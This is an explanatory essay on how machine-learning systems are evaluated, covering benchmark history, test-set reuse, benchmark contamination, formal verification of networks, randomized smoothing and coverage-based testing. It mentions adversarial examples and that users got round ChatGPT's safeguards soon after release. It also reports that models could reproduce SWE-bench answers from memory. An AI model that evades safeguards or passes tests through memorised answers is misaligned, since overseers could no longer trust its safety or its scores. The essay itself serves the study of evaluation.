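Researchers had been judging learned programs by held-out tests for about thirty years when Zhang and colleagues trained their network on random labels. The practice grew out of a dispute about research money. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech-recognition researchers of attracting funds through glamour and deceit. He wrote that they built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything certain from them. Most American researchers then left the field or limited themselves to very small problems.

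Fred Jelinek was an engineer who led IBM's speech research from 1972. In a 2010 obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman credits his group with finding a way to judge algorithms regardless of the theory behind them. The group compared algorithms on the same training and test data, using a score that a computer could calculate, so anyone could see whether an algorithm made fewer mistakes than the last one.

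### A common task

In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and applied the same idea to competing research groups. Liberman calls it the common task method. Every group works on the same task with the same training data. A neutral body (for DARPA, the standards agency NIST) prepares the test data and keeps them out of training. Every group's results are then scored with one formula agreed in advance.

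Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But in *fairness and machine learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) quote the speech researcher Kenneth Church, who recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. An early product of the programme was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 people each reading ten sentences, whose first version was released on CD-ROM in December 1988.

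The method made it easier for newcomers to join, and it gave DARPA evidence that the research it funded was making gradual progress, even when there was no product. Over several decades, many small improvements led to usable speech recognition and machine translation.

Other fields picked up parts of the method. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online in what became the UCI repository, so that researchers could compare their results with earlier ones. From 2006 to 2009 the film-rental company Netflix ran a million-dollar contest to predict customers' ratings, which drew 44,014 entries. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner. The ImageNet competition, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000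 categories. It became the main test for deep networks.

Test scores were standard well before anyone showed how badly the classical bounds did on deep networks. TIMIT came out a year before Baum and Haussler calculated how many examples a network needs, and the last ImageNet competition was held the same year the random-label paper reached a conference. The failure of the bounds left theorists without a justification they had hoped to supply, but practitioners carried on as before. By then, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new algorithm was justified largely by beating the best previous score on a benchmark, a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring.

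### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google received an award for work of lasting value at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He said in his talk that machine learning had "become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers relied on techniques without knowing why they worked.

Yann LeCun of Facebook replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude had done harm before, when researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They turned instead to methods that came with proofs,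 which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

Rahimi said in *Response to Yann LeCun* that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let people explain their methods to one another. Benjamin Recht, who wrote the talk with him, added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they were asking mainly for better experiments, and regretted that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks". In a news report that Bownds (2018) reproduces, Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind similarly complained that a paper was more likely to be published if its algorithm won on a benchmark than if the paper explained how the software worked.

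LeCun had the stronger historical argument, since a field that insisted on guarantees would have missed its most successful method. But steam engines also killed people when their boilers burst, and it helped to know why. Rahimi had made a similar point about the stakes. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that "alchemy is fine" for photo-sharing services. Neither man suggested going back to generalization bounds or doubted that test scores could show which method worked better.

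### Why reuse should spoil a test

There was good reason to doubt scores on public benchmarks. The guarantee for a held-out test holds only if the network is chosen in advance, but on a public benchmark a researcher tries a network, looks at the score, changes something and tries again. The hundredth network then depends on the test data through the previous 99 scores. Barocas and colleagues quote a 1973 textbook that called this "training on the testing data", and a later one that advises keeping the test set in a vault until the end of the project.

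Picking the best of many results rewards luck, as Hardt (2015) warned in *The reusable holdout*, and using feedback from earlier scores makes the problem much worse. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 1,000 lists of answers chosen by tossing coins. The luckiest list will score about 51.6 per cent. The contestant can do better by using all the scores and reversing every answer in the lists that scored below 50 per cent. The lists are then right about 50.4 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote among them scores about 60 per cent. With 10,000 lists, the vote scores about 79 per cent. It would still score about 50 per cent on new questions, because the contestant has learned only about the answers to this test.

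Researchers run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets and, without meaning to, learn a little about the answers from each score. By 2019 it was reasonable to suspect that much of the progress on the best-known benchmarks wasn't real.

### The rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether published models would perform as well on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took images from the original sources, and for ImageNet they used only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the old ones. They also followed the original labelling instructions, with two graduate students taking the place of CIFAR-10's original student labellers. They then ran models published over a decade on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

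| Test | Model | Accuracy on old test (%) | Accuracy on new test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the old test | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a widely used network | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet | Best on the old test | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a widely used network | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5 | 44.0 |

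Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. Chance could explain only about a point, so the two main explanations left were that researchers had fitted their models to the old test images or that the new images were harder.

Overfitting to the test does not seem to have been the main cause, because the models finished in almost the same order on the new tests as on the old ones. If it had been, the newest models, which researchers had tuned through the most rounds of scores, should have lost part of their lead on the new images. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet tests, and the leader on the old one came third on the new one, within a tenth of a point of the winner. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10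 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

The preserved order is stronger evidence than those slopes. An accurate model has few points left to lose, and measured by errors, the best CIFAR-10 model fared worse than the older method. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while the older method's did not quite double. Recht and colleagues show that this pattern fits a simple model in which each network has a level of skill, each image has a level of difficulty, and the new images are harder for every network. They acknowledge that they can't exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

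The difficulty of the images depended on a small detail of the labelling. For each candidate photograph, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of online workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they matched the workers' agreement rates to those for the old test, but rose by 2.1 points when they chose the photographs with the highest agreement.

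In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in the matching. With only about ten workers per photograph, some photographs got a high agreement rate by luck, so the chosen ones were harder than their rates suggested. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of their estimated 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

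Machine-learning contests also provide evidence against widespread overfitting. Kaggle, a company that runs them, ranks entrants on one test set during a contest and on a second, used only once, at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and reports little sign of substantial overfitting.

Researchers still don't fully know why reusing test sets did so little damage. One reason may be that they usually publish a score only if it clearly beats the record. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt turned this habit into an algorithm called the Ladder, which reveals a new score only if it beats the best so far by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old record. This provably keeps the record accurate. The contestant with the coin-toss lists would learn almost nothing from the Ladder, because hardly any list would beat the record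 by enough to reveal its score.

### Answers in the training data

Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), thinks benchmarks mainly produce rankings. In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

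Language models can also make the rankings unreliable. They train on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. A weaker model can then beat a better one because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material for the task before comparing them. When a ranking combines many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top.

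SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is a well-documented case of contamination. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each task, and stopped using it in February 2026. It explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the published fix or exact details of the problem, and Gemini could do so when given only the task's identification number.

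The tests were faulty too. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 per cent). One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. Near that ceiling, a higher score could easily mean that a model had memorised more of the answers.

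A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, took many years to reach this point. Many networks now misclassify fewer than 50 of its 10,000 test images, so a lead of five images could be luck. On SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a harder replacement for an earlier coding benchmark, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

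OpenAI then audited that set too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. On that estimate, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole test.

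Researchers have also tried to make benchmarks harder as models improve, by repeatedly collecting new examples that the current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Ranking systems and trusting one

Wayne's programme needed to know which research groups were making progress, and a funder can learn that from a ranking even if the scores are inaccurate. Harder images or a few wrong labels usually lower every competitor's score without changing the order. Hardt's group found that when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank systems is to collect one label for each example, rather than several for fewer examples. Labels collected this way, however, are a poor basis for estimating how often a system is wrong.

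Anyone deciding whether a system is safe to use needs to know how often it will fail in their own setting, how bad the failures will be, and whether that is acceptable. The best CIFAR-10 network still ranked first on the new test, but its error rate nearly tripled, even though the new images came from the same source and had gone through the same labelling process. The old ranking would have helped a buyer choose the best network, but its old score of 98.4 per cent would have badly misled a buyer who could tolerate errors in only 2 per cent of cases.

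An overall score can also hide higher error rates for some groups. Only 26 of TIMIT's 630 speakers were recorded as Black, and Barocas and colleagues report that commercial speech recognition still works less well for some racial groups than for others.

Developers nevertheless use benchmark scores in safety decisions. OpenAI says that its coding results inform its release decisions, and that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. In a contest, the model would rank a few places lower, but if a release decision depends on whether the model can do something dangerous, the developer could release a model that it should have held back.

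## What can be proved about a trained network?

A network with an excellent test score can still be wrong about an image that looks identical to one it gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched by computer for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter the network's answer. They found such a change for every image they tried, and people could hardly see the differences. AlexNet labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

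Random testing would have missed these adversarial examples. One of the networks misclassified only 1.64 per cent of handwritten test digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every digit in its training set, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. The network also misclassified about a fifth of the examples made for a larger network.

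*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to networks being largely linear. Suppose a unit adds up 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 3.9. If each pixel moves by the same amount in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.14.

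Adversarial examples revived interest in proof. Valiant had been willing to ignore unnatural inputs, but they are harder to ignore when somebody can make them on purpose. A failed search for adversarial examples doesn't rule them out, since a better search might succeed.

### Every input in a region

To verify a network f, we choose a region of inputs X and a property P, and try to prove that f(x) has property P for every x in X. This is Hoare's scheme for programs, with X as the precondition. To rule out adversarial examples near one photograph, we let X be the set of images whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most some small ε, and let P be the property that the label stays the same.

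X contains far too many images to try them all, so a verifier has to reason about ranges of values instead. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

f = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Here relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Interval arithmetic tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and f is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two units can never both be positive. Interval arithmetic therefore can't determine whether f ever exceeds 1.5.

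Splitting into two cases by the sign of a − b gives the true maximum. If a is at least b, the second unit gives 0 and f = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first unit gives 0 and f = b − a, which is also at most 1. The maximum is therefore 1.

Once we know which units are on, a network like this only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results, and a standard method called linear programming can find the maximum quickly. But n units can be on or off in up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

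### Collision avoidance for drones

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella were verifying networks by 2010, before anyone had described adversarial examples. They replaced each unit's smooth curve with straight pieces and gave the result to a general-purpose solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that the real network didn't share, they refined the pieces and tried again. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method could handle at most 20 hidden units.

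Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check but that probably no method can find one quickly in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let x, y and z each be 1 for true or 0 for false. Then

1 − relu(1 − x − y − z)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A network can compute one such term for every clause of a long formula and add them up. Asking whether the total can reach the number of clauses is the same as asking whether any assignment makes the whole formula true, which is a famously hard problem.

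A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easier in other cases. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and fixes these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit have failed to settle it. It also keeps narrowing the range of each unit's input, and a unit whose input is always positive needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

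"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs, which are the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

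Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so there are always untested cases in between. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. In one network, Reluplex found an input where the advice disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain it.

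Katz and colleagues specified that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached a result. The team accepted the behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

### Straight lines and branching

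Later verifiers mostly replaced intervals with straight-line bounds. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units of the small network gives

f ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a and b cancel, so we get the exact maximum without splitting any units. In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier splits one undecided unit into its on and off cases and recalculates the bounds for each. It drops a case as soon as the bounds prove the property for it. Graphics processors can work on many cases at once.

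The best tools in an annual contest still use this method, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. In the main track, thirteen tools tried to prove or disprove 3,373 properties of 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 and found counterexamples to 1,182, which is 94 per cent of the total. Its results varied a good deal between kinds of network:

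| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice meets a stated rule throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 |
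| VGG-16, an image network | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu problems, which originally took from seconds to days to solve, now often take a few seconds. The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, are tiny but hard to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear function for the verifier to bound. Their designers had also reduced the number of layers to make verification easier, and the networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

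Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is only weak evidence that ACT is better. The α,β-CROWN team designed these problems and left out those for which it could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would seldom have been shown to be wrong. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. One established tool gave 94 wrong answers, or counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, and even the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second and gave none. Rounding also causes problems, much like the overflow in the one-line program. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on rounded numbers, so an input very close to the boundary can be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. Ladner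 and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network in the contest classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, compared with more than 98 per cent for the best ordinary networks. For 66.0 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the network's answer. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the two figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

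The figure of 66.0 per cent combines proof with testing. Each proof covers only the surroundings of one test image. To estimate the figure for new images, we have to treat the 10,000 test images as a sample, as with any held-out test. If nobody used them to choose the network, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true figure is at least 64.8 per cent.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its best-known form in 2019. To classify an image, we make many copies, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, run the network on all of them and take the most common answer.

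A small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a share p of the votes, greater than a half, then no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet image, this is only 0.003 per value, less than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Concentrated on one value, it is enough to turn black to white.

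The theorem is exact, but p can only be estimated, because calculating it exactly would take infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which left a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test images against changes of size up to 0.5. Like the PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee covers a randomised version of the network, not the original.

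### What the formulas leave out

Nearly all these image proofs cover only images close to a known image, because closeness is easy to write as a formula (no pixel differs by more than ε). They show that the network's label stays the same across those images, but not that it is correct, so a network that gives every image the same label would pass. Even if the network labels the known image correctly, the proof does not cover a new picture of a pedestrian crossing the road, because that picture will not be within 2/255 per pixel of any photograph in the test set.

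Some of the contest's problems are designed to get closer to what people mean. In one, a trained network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate is always close to the request. The generator has only five inputs, which makes the proof manageable, and the winner settled 20 of 21 such problems. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Brian Cantwell Smith's objection about the moon over Greenland applies here too, because the model of the world is now a trained network, which may have left something out.

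Proofs about the sentence classifiers have a similar gap. These classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the property covers the smallest box that contains the numbers for a question and its machine-made paraphrases. The winner disproved 662 of these properties and proved 418. A proof does not cover the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

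Honesty depends on how a statement relates to the facts and to what the speaker believes. Nobody knows how to write either relation, even roughly, as a condition on a language model's inputs and outputs.

### Proofs from a network's mechanism

Proving a network's overall accuracy needs a different approach from proving how it behaves on inputs close to a single image. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tried to shorten proofs of overall accuracy by first working out how the network does its job. This uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that a network's weights carry out.

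Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, with about 8,300 weights each, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. This task is easy to specify. The networks turned out to use a simple method. They multiply the attention a number gets by about 3.4 for every increase of 1 in its value, so the largest number gets nearly all of the attention. They then copy whichever number gets the most.

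There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which is 99.92 per cent on average. Gross and colleagues used part of the explanation to construct a proof that had to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers. It took about 2^25 operations, 4 million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. A shorter proof took 2^21 operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent, and some other proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

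The guarantees weaken because the explanation doesn't account for everything in the weights. The unexplained part looks like small random errors, which mostly cancel when the network runs. But a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors, and these allowances multiply as more parts of the network interact. That is discouraging for language models, which have many layers instead of one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests that the method may be more useful for judging explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

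### Guarantees about the world

The most ambitious recent proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It calls for a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in very capable systems. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had examined it for months. Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), make much the same objection as Smith, and add that nobody can model people, biology or society in enough detail to cover the threats that matter most. Dalrymple and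 colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or learning them from data. The proposal is more plausible for a narrow system with well-understood physics, such as a power grid controller, than for a general-purpose assistant, where the critics have the better case.

Proofs are becoming much easier to find. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, which OpenAI released in October 2026 with a version for the proof checker Lean. It was one of hundreds of mathematical results that the company published that day, and the Xena Project reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. AI systems could plausibly produce proofs like the one for seL4 at a fraction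 of the cost, including proofs about the ordinary software that surrounds a network. But a proof needs a precise statement to prove. Mathematicians had written one for the Unique Games Conjecture more than twenty years earlier, while nobody has written one for "the assistant is honest" or "the car stops for pedestrians".

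## Do software-testing methods work on neural networks?

Software engineers rarely prove programs correct, but they have systematic ways of testing them. From 2017, researchers adapted many of these methods to neural networks. A tester has to choose inputs that are likely to expose faults and then recognise wrong answers, often without a full specification. The methods for recognising wrong answers have worked fairly well on networks, but the best-known methods for judging whether a set of tests is thorough mostly haven't.

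### Running every line

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. It is useful because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only for one particular number. Random tests will almost certainly miss that number, but a coverage report would show that the faulty line had never run. A tester could then work out which input reaches it.

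For a network, this measure is far too easy to satisfy. The slides *testing DNN* show that a neuron takes only a few lines of code. The computer repeats these lines for every neuron, and which of them run depends only on whether the neuron's total is positive. Almost any photograph makes some totals positive and others negative, so a single photograph can run all the code. Pei and colleagues found that one random input did this for most of the 15 networks they tested. Inputs differ in which neurons they activate, but that depends on the weights, which are data, not code.

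Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. Suppose a network has four neurons and we test it on two images:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second image | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If t is 0.5, the first image activates neurons 1 and 4, and the second activates neurons 1 and 2. Together they cover three of the four neurons, or 75 per cent. The same two images cover all four if t is 0, and only half if t is 0.75. The score therefore depends heavily on a threshold the tester has to pick.

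With t set to 0.75, ten random inputs covered at most 34 per cent of the neurons in any of the 15 networks, and 0.3 per cent in one large ImageNet network.

### DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues built neuron coverage into a tool called DeepXplore, which also uses an older method, differential testing. The tester gives the same input to several programs that are meant to do the same job and looks for disagreements. Xuejun Yang's group used this method to find bugs in C compilers. If two networks classify a picture as a car and a third classifies it as a face, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without anyone having to label the picture.

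DeepXplore starts from an ordinary input that all the networks classify alike, for example as a car. It picks one network at random and changes the input little by little to raise this total:

(the other networks' confidence in "car") − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in "car") + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

The terms for confidence push the chosen network's answer away from the others', and the last term rewards activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to decide how much each part counts. At each step, DeepXplore calculates the gradient, which shows how the total would respond to a small change in each pixel, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the total. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, whereas DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. When the chosen network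 gives a different answer from the rest, DeepXplore keeps the input as a test.

DeepXplore limits its changes to keep the inputs realistic. For images, it may only brighten or darken the whole picture, or cover parts of it with black rectangles that imitate dirt or an obstruction on the lens. For Android apps, it may only add entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so that the app still works.

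The DeepXplore team tested three networks for each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDFs and malicious Android apps. With 2,000 starting inputs for each network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, averaging about one a second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. DeepXplore's tests covered 34.4 per cent more neurons than the same number of random tests, and retraining on DeepXplore's tests improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

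DeepXplore's success at finding faults seems to come mostly from its search for inputs on which networks disagree. When Pei and colleagues ran it on images of digits with and without the reward for activating new neurons, the reward raised coverage by just over one percentage point and lowered the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. They argued that the disagreements found with the reward were more diverse. But they measured diversity by how much each image had changed from its original, and two heavily changed images can still expose the same fault.

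Disagreement between networks is an imperfect guide to error. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran DeepXplore's code and found that it missed errors that all the networks shared and flagged some correct answers. Many tasks also lack several good networks to compare, or the same experts built the networks with the same mistakes. The networks must differ enough for the search to find disagreements. When Pei and colleagues compared two digit-recognition networks whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

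### Finer measures of coverage

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) kept the idea of coverage but divided the network's activity more finely, using a set of criteria called DeepGauge. K-multisection coverage takes the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides it into k equal sections, and counts how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts how often the tests push a neuron outside that range. Another criterion counts the neurons that are among the most active in their layer on at least one test.

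A stricter approach borrows from aviation, where guidance for the most critical software calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an alarm should sound if it detects smoke or heat and is switched on. Four tests are enough:

| Smoke | Heat | Switched on | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Silent |
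| Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |
| No | No | Yes | Silent |
| No | Yes | Yes | Sounds |

The middle two tests differ only in smoke, the last two only in heat, and the first and last only in the switch.

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues treated a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. Two inputs cover the pair if the earlier neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches too. Three variants also count large changes in a neuron's output. On ten small digit-recognition networks, their search covered 87 to 100 per cent of the pairs under the basic version. Between 6 and 19 per cent of the resulting tests were adversarial examples.

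Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo presented in 2019, measures how unusual a test input's pattern of neuron outputs is compared with those produced by the training data. The tester either estimates how likely the pattern would be in training or calculates its distance from the patterns seen there. To measure coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values into bands and counts how many contain at least one test input. By this measure, a good set of tests contains inputs that range from familiar to strange.

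### The evidence against coverage

Neuron coverage can reach its maximum after only a few inputs. Sekhon got 100 per cent coverage on LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, with two inputs and an activation threshold of 0, because most inputs activate nearly all of its neurons. Many errors turned up only when coverage was already at 100 per cent.

Dividing the network's activity more finely makes maximum coverage harder to reach, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that this doesn't help. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space, while natural images were very sparse in it. One correct answer in a region therefore gives little assurance about the rest of it. They also suspected that earlier studies had found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage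 had little to do with it. This fits the results of Sun and colleagues, who always searched for the closest pair of inputs that met their requirements, which is also a good way to find adversarial examples.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained 25 networks on digits or small photographs, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on the adversarial examples from each attack, for a total of 100 networks. They then compared eight coverage criteria with estimates of robustness, such as the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, neuron coverage had a correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the estimated size of that change. Only one criterion correlated positively with it, weakly and only for the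 photographs.

This comparison is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because coverage is supposed to distinguish good tests from poor ones, and here the tests stayed the same while the networks varied. In a second, more relevant comparison, Dong and colleagues measured how much the adversarial examples raised coverage and how much more robust each network became after retraining on them. They found almost no relation between the two, and the only significant correlations were negative. They suggest this is because a programmer who finds a bug can fix the faulty line, whereas retraining may produce what is really a new network with its own faults.

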